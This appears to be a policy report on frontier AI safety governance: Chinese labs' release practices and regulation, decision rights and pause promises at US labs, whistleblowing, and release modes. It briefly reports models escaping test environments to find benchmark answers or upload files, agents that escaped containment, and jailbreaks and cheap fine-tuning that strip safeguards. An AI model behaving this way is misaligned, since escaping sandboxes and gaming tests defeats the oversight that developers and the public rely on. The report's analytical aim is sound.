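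GLM-5.4 runs some of its layers several times, so it can do more computation without more weights. Z.ai found that the model easily slips into very long thinking, but that this kept improving its results (Luo (2026), in *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域*). GLM-5.5 may soon replace it as the flagship. Lü (2026), in *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出*, reports that Z.ai's management expected to launch GLM-5.5 in December, with about 3 trillion weights, four times as many as the current base model.

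### The move towards hosted models

Alibaba has moved furthest towards closed models. Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Qwen3.7-Max were available only as hosted models, and *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* describes them as part of a shift from open to closed models, with only less capable ones free to download. On 3 August, Alibaba announced Qwen3.8-Max and said it planned to publish the weights a week later, which Quartz (2026) called a first for the company at this scale. The next flagship, Qwen4-Max, is closed. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts it with earlier Qwen flagships, but of those only Qwen3.8-Max was open.

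Even that release had limits. The downloadable version handles only text and lacks the hosted model's million-token context window, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. A company that builds a model service or coding assistant on it and earns more than $50 million a year must get a separate licence. Shortly before the weights were due, TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) reported that Alibaba wanted a share of large commercial users' revenue. These terms suggest that Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max mainly for commercial reasons, though the decision still has the safety benefits of any hosted model. Alibaba has promised to publish the weights of smaller Qwen4 models.

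Z.ai still publishes weights, but later and in stages. It introduced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned, and Z.ai wanted to strengthen the model's protections first. It missed its announced release date and published the weights on 28 August (KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026)). *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, as saying that, to the best of their knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons before. Anthropic, a competitor, judged the protections still weak in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

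Z.ai first released GLM-5.4 to subscribers to its coding plan and users of several coding tools. API access was to follow after a safety assessment, and Z.ai plans to publish the weights "in a responsible way", Luo reports. The order is odd, since subscribers got the model, and could misuse it, before the assessment was finished. But Z.ai can still fix any fault the assessment finds before it publishes the weights.

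DeepSeek shows no sign of a similar move. Its weights were available within a day of the launch of V4.1-Flash.

### Who does the safety work

Z.ai has a Safety Center, where ten or more technical staff work on the safety of its products. The Future of Life Institute considered Z.ai more open than the other Chinese companies it graded, and credited it with building some safety research into its products, some useful incident-response arrangements, and measures against threats from internal deployment. Ten people could run a filter and investigate complaints, but they would struggle to do all five jobs of a safety function. Alignment research in particular is different work from product safety. Other Z.ai staff probably do some alignment research, and someone there certainly tests for dangerous abilities, because GLM-5.3's model card reports results from hacking tests.

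At Alibaba, the Qwen team is responsible for the safety of the model itself, and the Alibaba security team adds a second layer. This division makes sense for a company that also runs a large cloud business, because security staff can watch accounts and traffic that model developers never see. It works less well for an open-weight model such as Qwen3.8-Max, because the second layer does not cover downloaded copies.

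Much less is known about DeepSeek and Moonshot. The institute did not grade Moonshot, and it listed no progress for DeepSeek. Their technical papers show that both have done safety work. The version of DeepSeek's R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025 describes a filter around the company's hosted service, which looks for risky keywords and passes suspicious conversations to another model for review. DeepSeek found the model much easier to jailbreak without this filter, and advised people who run the weights themselves to add something similar. The *South China Morning Post* reported the same month, citing an unnamed source, that the company had also tested for self-replication and hacking ability, but DeepSeek published no results.

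Moonshot's July 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 compares how well that model and other Chinese open-weight models resist harmful requests and several kinds of jailbreak. Such papers describe the tests but not who can act on the results. Outsiders don't know how many people at DeepSeek or Moonshot work on safety, whom they report to, or whether they can delay a release.

The Future of Life Institute found no clear whistleblowing channel for employees at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai.

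### What a public service must do

China's main rules for chatbots are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since 15 August 2023. They apply to companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through an API. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers any general-purpose chatbot.

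A company first tests the service itself, then submits the results and other documents to the regulator's provincial office, which can run tests of its own. A technical document of February 2024, later developed into a national standard, describes what the company must test. It lists 31 risks, including political content the state forbids, discrimination, infringement of commercial rights and violations of privacy. The tests work like this:

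- The company writes at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. It draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- It writes at least 500 questions the model should refuse and draws at least 300. The model must refuse at least 95% of these.
- It writes at least 500 harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as Chinese history and politics, and again draws at least 300. The model may refuse no more than 5%.

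The third test is useful because without it a company could pass the second with a model that refuses everything. The first test allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. That may be tolerable for offensive remarks, where the harm grows with their number, but it would be far too lax for instructions on making a pathogen, where one complete answer could be enough. Under the document, companies should also pay attention to models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and to misuse for malware and for biological or chemical weapons, but its pass marks do not cover those abilities.

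The company also has duties after registration. Since 1 September 2025, it has had to label AI-generated content with both a visible notice and hidden information in the file. It can provide a file without the visible label if a user asks, but it must then make the user responsible for labelling the file and keep a record for at least six months. If the company finds illegal content, it must stop generating it, correct the model and report the matter.

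The regulator can inspect a service, require the company to explain its training data and algorithms, and suspend the service in serious cases. It publishes a list of registered services, which shows that DeepSeek's chatbot passed its tests, but it does not publish the test results.

### Duties that do not follow the weights

Publishing weights does not by itself count as offering a service to the public. The Interim Measures exclude organisations that develop generative AI without providing it to people in mainland China. Someone who uses the weights to run a chatbot there takes on the duties of a service provider, which do not apply to users in other countries.

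| Duty | Public service in mainland China | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Security assessment and registration | The company that runs the service | None for publication alone |
| Tests of answers and refusals | The company that runs the service | None for publication alone |
| Labels on AI-made content | The service, with further duties for platforms that spread the content | Only when someone uses the weights in a service |
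| Stopping and reporting illegal content | The company that runs the service | The developer cannot do this for downloaded copies |
| Inspection by the regulator | The service, its training data and algorithms | Only when someone uses the weights in a service |

These rules therefore apply to Kimi K3.1 Pro when Moonshot offers it in an app to people in Shanghai, but not when someone in Berlin downloads it. A developer that wants Chinese business customers still benefits from registering, because the 2024 technical document told companies that build a service on somebody else's model to choose a registered one. But the tests apply to a service and do not cover retrained copies of the model.

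### Loss of control and the voluntary documents

The Chinese government has discussed more extreme dangers in policy documents that do not bind companies. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, warned that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to take control from people. Version 2.0, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control a guiding principle and gave more attention to open-source models, whose defects can spread to anything built on them. Neither version sets a capability threshold at which a company must delay a model.

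In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), signed the *AI Safety Commitments* of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent, and support research on frontier safety. These promises are reasonable, but a company could keep all of them and still release a model that its own tests had shown to be very dangerous.

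Z.ai had already promised more than that, because it was the only one of the four companies among the original signatories of the Seoul safety commitments. More than a year after the deadline in those commitments, the Future of Life Institute still could not find a safety framework from Z.ai.

A Chinese company writing such a framework could work from the detailed *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It covers misuse, loss of control, accidents and risks to society as a whole. For each serious danger, a developer sets a yellow line, which gives early warning, and a red line, which the model must not cross. A model below both lines can be released normally. One that has crossed a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a specific decision. If a model crosses a red line, the developer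 must suspend development or deployment until the risk has fallen. The developer also considers where people will use the model and who might attack with it, since the same ability can be more dangerous in one setting than another.

The laboratory applied the method to Chinese and foreign models of the time. It found that none had crossed a red line, or the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research, but it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical dangers. The models of late 2026 are much more capable, particularly at hacking, so these results are of little use in judging them. The results do show that Chinese institutions can run this kind of assessment, though the four companies have not published rules based on it.

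### How Moonshot reduced a model's hacking ability

Of the four companies, Moonshot gave the clearest numbers on a safety measure when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the open release would not extend what freely available models can do. It also trained a version with that material included and compared the two on its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

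| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the new model would have gained 57.2 percentage points over Kimi K3. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The released model is still far better at attacking software than its predecessor, probably because general programming skill also helps with exploits.

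Moonshot narrowly achieved its stated aim. The uncut Kimi would have beaten DeepSeek's model, which was already available to download, on this test, but the released version does not. However, this standard becomes looser each time a competitor publishes a stronger model.

The cuts may also be easy to reverse. In its announcement on the Kimi website, Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training. The model presumably retains whatever K3 learned about attacks during pretraining, and anyone with the weights, suitable data and enough computing power could supply the missing training. Moonshot has not published a test of how much that would cost. That figure would be the most useful addition, because it would show whether the cuts stop determined attackers or only casual ones.

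Alibaba took a similar approach with Qwen4-Max. Stan reports that the company kept training data on defensive work, such as finding and fixing flaws, removed data meant to improve attacks, and added safety training on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The two kinds of data are hard to separate because finding a flaw is also the first step of an attack. Because the model is hosted, Alibaba can at least see who is sending requests.

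Z.ai publishes less flattering safety results. In the "Emergent Cyber Capability" section of GLM-5.3's model card, it acknowledges that the model's cyber abilities grew faster than expected. The model's score on ExploitBench, the test of writing exploits that OpenAI also used for Astra, rose from 24.4 to 54.4 in one generation (KIberblick). This shows how dangerous the model has become, but without a safety framework there is no threshold to compare the score with.

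These disclosures contain less about models that misbehave on their own, although there were two examples in 2026. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August to look for a benchmark's answers online. In October the Canadian developer Cohere said that the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test. The Future of Life Institute had earlier praised Alibaba for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to act against their users' intentions.

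### Passive deference or binding law

The institute's reviewers accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai of "passive deference to regulation". They attributed the companies' ratings largely to China's regulatory environment, and thought that leaving everything to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" as a strategy for very advanced AI.

A law with inspections can bind a company more firmly than a policy the company wrote for itself. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were all able to weaken their promises to pause because they controlled the policies that contained them. Alibaba cannot amend the Interim Measures when a competitor gets ahead. It must register its chatbot before launch, and an official can ask how it trained the model. Western law has begun to add similar duties, but California's law still lets each developer write the framework it must follow.

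The reply holds for the dangers that the Chinese rules test, mostly forbidden or harmful content in a public service, but the criticism is largely justified for the dangers the reviewers had in mind. Loss of control appears mainly in guidance, the pass marks do not cover help with weapons as a separate ability, and none of the service duties apply to weights downloaded abroad. A company that does only what the law requires can therefore publish a model with dangerous abilities without measuring them.

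"Complete passivity" is too strong a description of the companies' behaviour since the reviewers' evidence ended on 3 June. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 in August, Moonshot cut its training data in October and Alibaba did the same in November. The rules on public services did not require any of these steps. The companies may have wanted to avoid trouble with the Chinese or American government, but they did more than wait for instructions. All three measures concerned hacking, where the danger had become obvious, and each company chose its own standard after seeing what its model could do.

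The Chinese government could make some of these choices compulsory. In October the commerce ministry proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing frontier models internationally. Brand and Lambert (2026) note in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that the proposal is not yet law and would approve open-source technology automatically. If it passes in that form, a company could face a review before offering a hosted model abroad, but not before releasing a downloadable one with the same abilities.

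## Who inside each company can stop a model

In China, a regulator can suspend a chatbot. Inside the large American developers, the power to stop a model belongs mostly to executives who are also responsible for its commercial success. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have published who those executives are, though Meta's account is ambiguous on one point, while Google DeepMind and xAI have not. Employees can advise against a release or report it, but none of the five companies has clearly given its safety staff a veto.

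### Decision rights at five companies

The table is current as of early December 2026 and is based on the companies' safety frameworks and the Future of Life Institute's reading of them. "Not disclosed" means the company has not published an answer, though it may have one.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluates | Frontier Red Team, alignment teams | Research leads for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement | Google DeepMind staff | Preparedness, alignment and red-teaming team; AI security team | Not disclosed |
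| Advises | Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group | Not disclosed | Director of Alignment and Risk; other reviewers "as needed" | Not disclosed |
| Decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | "Appropriate governance function", members not disclosed | Chief AI officer or, in one passage, the director | Not disclosed |
| May overrule | Board and Trust can refuse approval if the case rests on rivals' risks; otherwise unclear | Board | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
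| Oversees from the board | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Safety and Security Committee | No committee named | Whole board, for compliance | Not disclosed |

Only OpenAI's board has a published right to reverse any decision on a model. Its Safety and Security Committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, which gives the committee some distance from management. However, the Foundation has a financial interest in the company's sales, since it held shares worth about $130 billion after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. The board doesn't have to approve a release before launch, so it may learn of a bad decision only afterward.

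Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest to having a veto, because decisions to develop or deploy a model need the officer's approval. But the Future of Life Institute concluded from version 3.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy that the chief executive makes the "ultimate determination". The institute could not tell whether the board or the Trust can veto that decision.

A company's legal form also matters, because a board that cannot block a release may still be able to replace the chief executive. That is a slow and drastic way to settle a dispute about one launch. The Trust elects most of Anthropic's directors. Google and Meta are ordinary for-profit companies. xAI became a benefit corporation, with a duty to benefit society, in April 2023. It gave up that status in May 2024 but still claimed it in court a year later.

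### Three lines of defence

Banks and other regulated businesses often divide responsibility for risk among three groups, known as the three lines of defence. The people who run the business are responsible for the risks they create, so a loan officer answers for bad loans. Separate risk and compliance staff set limits and challenge the loan officers. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs, and report to the board rather than management.

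Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), applied this model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*. He argued that it would expose gaps in a company's coverage of risks and help the board supervise management. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, he argued for auditors in particular, because they can find practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and receive complaints from employees. He conceded that audits slow work down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether the auditors can recognise a bad practice.

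Anthropic's biological-weapons filters for contractors had an eleven-month gap, which shows why a company might want such an auditor. The auditor could have asked for proof that each required safeguard was running on every route into the model, a task that takes persistence more than expertise in biology.

The European code of practice asks its signatories for a similar structure. A member of management should support and monitor the work on severe risks, someone such as a chief audit executive should check that it is adequate, and a board committee or other independent body should oversee it.

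Anthropic partly meets this standard. Its senior risk official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves decisions, interprets the policy and oversees compliance with it, so the officer may have to judge decisions that he or she approved. Anthropic promises that a third party will check about once a year whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments, but it doesn't describe an internal audit. The Future of Life Institute quotes the policy as limiting the third-party review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could establish that Anthropic published a report on time but might not discover that a test was too easy.

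In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary, Williams and Freund object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest that Anthropic could require the board's approval before deploying any model above a certain level of ability. This would take little effort, and the directors would make a decision before the launch instead of reading a report afterwards.

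Meta does worse on this test. It refers to "all lines of defense" in its framework, but the Future of Life Institute found no internal or external audit there. The Director of Alignment and Risk does the work of a risk department but answers to Alexandr Wang, who runs the laboratory and approves its releases. This is like a bank's head of lending supervising its head of risk. A separate governance function periodically reviews Meta's risk management and checks compliance. If it answers to someone other than Wang, it provides some of the independence the director lacks.

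OpenAI's framework calls for independent audits of security controls for models rated High. These audits help protect against theft, but they don't cover the judgement that a model is safe to release. Google DeepMind's framework describes no audit.

### Should safety report to research?

OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive in July 2026. Supporters point out that much safety work cannot wait until a model is finished. The rewards used in training affect whether a model learns to cheat, and a monitor works better if its designers understand how the model reasons. Safety staff in a separate department may first see a model a few weeks before launch, when the main choices left are to release it or delay it. Safety staff inside research can ask for a change to the training run, and they have less trouble getting computing power and access to unfinished models.

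Opponents reply that a head of research is responsible for how good the next model is and how soon it is released. They can weaken a check without suppressing any findings, for example by giving evaluators one week instead of three or moving their best engineer to another project. The hypothetical Larch 3 crossed its threshold for cyberattacks only in a second round of tests. If that round had been cancelled, the decision would have looked like ordinary scheduling, and the model would have passed.

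There are good arguments both for placing safety staff close to research and for keeping them independent, but they apply to different jobs. Alignment researchers and the engineers who build safeguards help to make the model, so they should work close to the training run. Evaluators decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, and advisers judge the safeguards. Both groups are checking the builders' work, so someone other than the head of research should control their budget and promotions. OpenAI has put the builders and the evaluators under the same executive. Its Safety Advisory Group partly offsets this, but whoever makes the release decision also appoints the group's members.

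Moving the evaluators elsewhere in the company may not make them independent. Google's responsibility team was due to join a department that also lobbies for the company, and a chief executive usually wants the launch as much as the head of research does. Evaluators would be more independent if the board appointed the head of evaluation and had to approve that person's dismissal. The Future of Life Institute's comparison records no such rule at any of the five companies.

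OpenAI's experience in 2026 doesn't show whether keeping safety teams separate works better. The agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped before the reorganisation, so separate safety teams had not prevented a serious gap. A few weeks after the change, OpenAI delayed Astra, but that doesn't show whether the evaluators could get a delay that the research leadership opposed.

### Promises to pause

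A framework can also bind decision-makers by setting out in advance when they must stop. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened their promises of this kind.

| Company | Earlier promise | Current position | Clause that weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | To "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" if safeguards fell behind | Two narrow commitments to delay | Delay lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
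| OpenAI | To release only models rated "medium" or lower after safeguards | Release at High with safeguards; halt development at Critical until safeguards are specified | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards" |
| Google DeepMind | "We would put on hold further deployment or development" | No commitment to pause | May accept weaker security if it matches that of other developers |
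| Meta | "Stop" at Critical; "Do not release" at High | "Develop with mitigations"; "Deploy with mitigations" | Strictest access limits apply only where "commercially practicable" |

Google gradually weakened its promise to pause. In version 2.0 of its framework, a response plan "may involve" a pause, and the Future of Life Institute found no commitment to pause in versions 3.0 and 3.1. METR, however, counted version 3.0 among the policies with conditions for halting both deployment and development. The two organisations may be using different standards, since a rule that blocks a release until someone accepts a safety case is a condition for halting deployment but is weaker than a promise to stop.

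One of the institute's reviewers blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining safety frameworks "across the board". The order of events only partly supports this. OpenAI loosened its rules in April 2025, and Google had dropped its commitment by December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund had worried that other companies would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse. Meta's change came six weeks after Anthropic's, which is consistent with that worry but doesn't prove it.

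Anthropic's old promise was also less absolute than its main text suggested. Williams and Freund point to an exception in a footnote. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic later widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic said it might lower its own protections and would press the US government to act. Many readers still took the promise as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

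Each of the current clauses rewards a different kind of behaviour:

- Anthropic's depends on whether it believes it has a significant lead. Competitors keep their best models secret, so Anthropic can nearly always find reasons for doubt. The company has a commercial reason to claim a lead when it talks to customers and to deny one when it applies this clause.
- OpenAI's gives it a reason to let a less careful company release first. OpenAI has attached limits to the clause, but the competitor need not have a framework, so one careless developer can lower the standard for everyone with a similar clause.
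- Google's makes the industry's usual level of security good enough. Google gains little by spending more than its competitors, and a competitor with the same rule gains little by spending more than Google.
- Meta's doesn't mention competitors, but they affect what is commercially practicable. A restriction that slows Meta's researchers costs more when another company is about to release a better model.

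Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute warned that such conditions encourage a race to the bottom. The argument for them is that a fixed promise also creates a bad incentive. If crossing a threshold means a very expensive pause, the company has a strong reason to find that its model has not crossed it. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about Anthropic's change but came to prefer it to a promise the company would not keep. They had already thought a real pause unlikely.

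They also point to a commitment in the opposite direction. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's protections are more effective, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided the cost is comparable, so a careful competitor can raise Anthropic's standard. Requiring approval from the board and the Trust also helps, because the chief executive can't proceed just by citing competitors' risks.

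The people who judge the tests come under pressure if a company's promise is fixed, as do the people who compare the company with its rivals if the promise is conditional. Whether either promise holds depends heavily on whether those people are independent of the executives who want the release.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but neither offered to go first. The Future of Life Institute noted that the proposals did not define what would start a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

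### Staff use and the timing of outside tests

A decision on whether to release a model may come too late if thousands of employees are already using it. In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked whether outside safety tests had finished before "broad internal deployment", meaning that many teams beyond those developing or testing the model could use it for normal work. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* lists xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral as not responding.

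| Company | Outside tests finished | Safeguards reported for staff use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | After broad staff use | Monitoring of internal coding agents |
| Meta | Before broad staff use | None given in the survey |
| Z.ai | No outside tests | Misuse filters, logs kept for at least 30 days, analysis of all use, live monitoring |
| Anthropic | No answer | Vary with the product, the type of harm and the use |
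| Google DeepMind | No answer | None given in the survey |

The institute says in its summary that only OpenAI disclosed the timing, but its detailed results also include Meta's answer. The answers concern early 2026 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark.

OpenAI had also answered "after" in the previous survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), meaning that outside testing came after internal use. One practical reason is that outside testers want a nearly finished model, while employees start using one earlier. But a model that can damage the company's systems could do so before outsiders test it. OpenAI could let outsiders test an early version before broad staff use and repeat the most important tests on the final one.

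OpenAI's view of the danger changed between the surveys. In 2025 it cited its rule that Critical models need safeguards during development, and said it had no such models. In 2026 it wrote that a High level of hacking ability already makes internal use a concern, because a model inclined to copy itself elsewhere or sabotage research might succeed. It also said that a powerful reasoning model reads the full record of its internal coding agents' work, including their written reasoning. That monitoring did not cover the test from which the Hugging Face agents escaped, so it missed the danger OpenAI had just described.

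Z.ai reported the longest list of safeguards, but it has no published safety framework. It also admitted that its requirements for staff use are less strict than those for release. Z.ai chose its answers from a list of options on a form. The Future of Life Institute found no public plan to compare these answers with and cannot verify what companies tell it.

Meta's framework, unlike its survey answers, commits the company to regularly assessing whether internal use could cause a catastrophe and to giving the authorities a summary where appropriate. Anthropic lists some of the stricter controls on internal use only as recommendations for the industry. One is to enforce usage rules against every employee, including the chief executive. This matters because the person with the most authority over a release could also misuse an unreleased model.

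### Employees who object

An employee who thinks a model is unsafe can try to reach someone with the power to stop it. The Future of Life Institute scored companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on each of 29 features, which it based on international standards with some additions for AI. It scored missing information as zero. Most of xAI's score comes from its answers to the 2025 survey.

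| Average score | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and coverage | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigations | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks on the system itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The top three scores are close, but outsiders can check Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies more easily because both companies publish them. Google and Meta keep their full policies private, and their scores rely partly on what they told the institute.

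Anthropic got no points for acknowledging a report within seven days or giving feedback within three months. California's Senate Bill 53 partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to provide an anonymous channel for reports of catastrophic danger or breaches of the law, and to give the employee monthly updates on the investigation. No company got points for monitoring retaliation during the year after an investigation, when a manager could quietly demote the person who complained.

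OpenAI's weak point was contact with outsiders. It scored zero for protecting employees who report AI risks to outside safety bodies, and 2 out of 10 for protecting reports that the company had deceived evaluators, regulators or the public, or withheld safety results. Its policy protects disclosures to government agencies that enforce the law, but METR is a private organisation. OpenAI's dispute with the three safety researchers it dismissed in October is partly about contact with METR. A clear rule on what staff may tell an invited evaluator would have made the dispute easier to resolve.

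The companies also differ in how much they restrict what former employees can say. Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024. OpenAI told the institute that its confidentiality clauses can limit public statements but not internal reports or reports to regulators, and that it uses non-disparagement clauses only in specific mutual agreements. Meta scored zero on whether it exempts safety concerns from such agreements, and a former director faces a $50,000 fine each time she breaches hers.

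Few public disputes at these companies directly concern whether a model was safe to release, but they show how the companies treat dissent. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed a plan for erotic content in ChatGPT, citing sexual discrimination. An AI engineer at Google DeepMind who had protested against the company's military work for Israel brought an unfair dismissal claim in Britain. Google disputes his account and denies dismissing him for his opinions. The institute knew of no public retaliation case at Anthropic.

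A written ban on retaliation has limited use in such cases because the two sides disagree about why the employee had to leave. An independent appeal would help more. Google scored 5 out of 10 for letting employees appeal the outcome of an investigation, and the other four companies scored zero.

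## Hosted, restricted, withheld and open-weight releases compared

Whoever approves a release also decides how much control the company keeps over the model. If a hosted model helps people write malware, its developer can change the filter the same day. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a safer version and hope that people switch to it. A developer can also withhold a model for use only by its own staff and systems.

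### What the developer can still do

The last column of the table describes copies that people download and run themselves.

| | Withheld | Restricted | Hosted for everyone | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | The developer's staff | Approved organisations | Any customer | Anyone with enough hardware |
| Monitor use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Filter requests and replies | Yes | Yes, often less strictly | Yes | No |
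| Ban a user | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fix a fault | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only in a new version; old copies remain |
| Withdraw the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The powers in the first three columns help only if the developer notices a problem. A banned user can open another account, and a careful attacker can split a harmful project into requests that look innocent. Still, Anthropic was able to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer in June 2026, which nobody could do to a model whose weights are on thousands of private computers.

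The safety of a restricted release depends on how carefully the developer vets users and how well those users protect their accounts. Approved users often get weaker filters, so a thief can do more damage with one of their accounts than with an ordinary one.

A developer's filters and monitors don't apply to downloaded weights because they are separate programs on the developer's servers. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* reports that Z.ai screened risky requests to GLM-5.3, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training is part of the weights, and further training can undo it while leaving the model's knowledge intact. In *Open weights, no brakes*, Vonk (2026) puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200.

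### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to make the larger one as dangerous as it could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that measuring how often a released model refuses has a basic flaw, because a determined attacker will alter the model first. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and at least $1 million of computing time, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They then altered the model as that attacker would, using OpenAI's best training methods.

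One altered version refused almost no dangerous requests and did about as well as before on general science questions. The researchers trained another version on biology problems and let it use a web browser, and trained a third on 264 hacking puzzles. OpenAI has not released any of them.

The researchers compared these versions with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High threshold. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It was generally the strongest open-weight model, though usually by a small margin. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3 in hacking, and no model completed a simulated network attack without hints. According to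 OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model did not reach High in either area.

This was a much better test than counting refusals, though it may have missed some of what the model could do because the training data were small and the tools simple. The researchers also gave the malicious training only to gpt-oss, so they probably overstated its lead over the other open-weight models. As a precaution, OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets used to train gpt-oss, but the researchers found that this had little visible effect. The model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted model trained without that cut.

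The conclusion about gpt-oss still holds, but it offers little reassurance about newer models. Gpt-oss often failed at hacking because it mismanaged its time, struggled with tools and abandoned promising approaches. Developers have since put great effort into fixing these weaknesses. In 2025 the best released models were also well below OpenAI's High rating for hacking. A year later, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rates High. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Sol was still ahead on ExploitBench.

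OpenAI also argued that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could each pass this test and together reach a High or Critical level. Moonshot applied a similar test to Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model it released was still far more capable than any model OpenAI had compared with gpt-oss.

### Anthropic's assessment of GLM-5.3

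Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published its assessment of GLM-5.3 a month after Z.ai released the weights. According to Vonk, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On a second test, which required taking control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero on that test.

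One researcher also set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day and personally spent less than an hour on the task. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards give malicious people significantly more hacking ability, though they accepted that defenders can use the model too. Better refusals would have stopped some casual users, but an attacker with $1,200 could have removed the refusals. The decision to publish the weights therefore mattered more than the quality of the safeguards.

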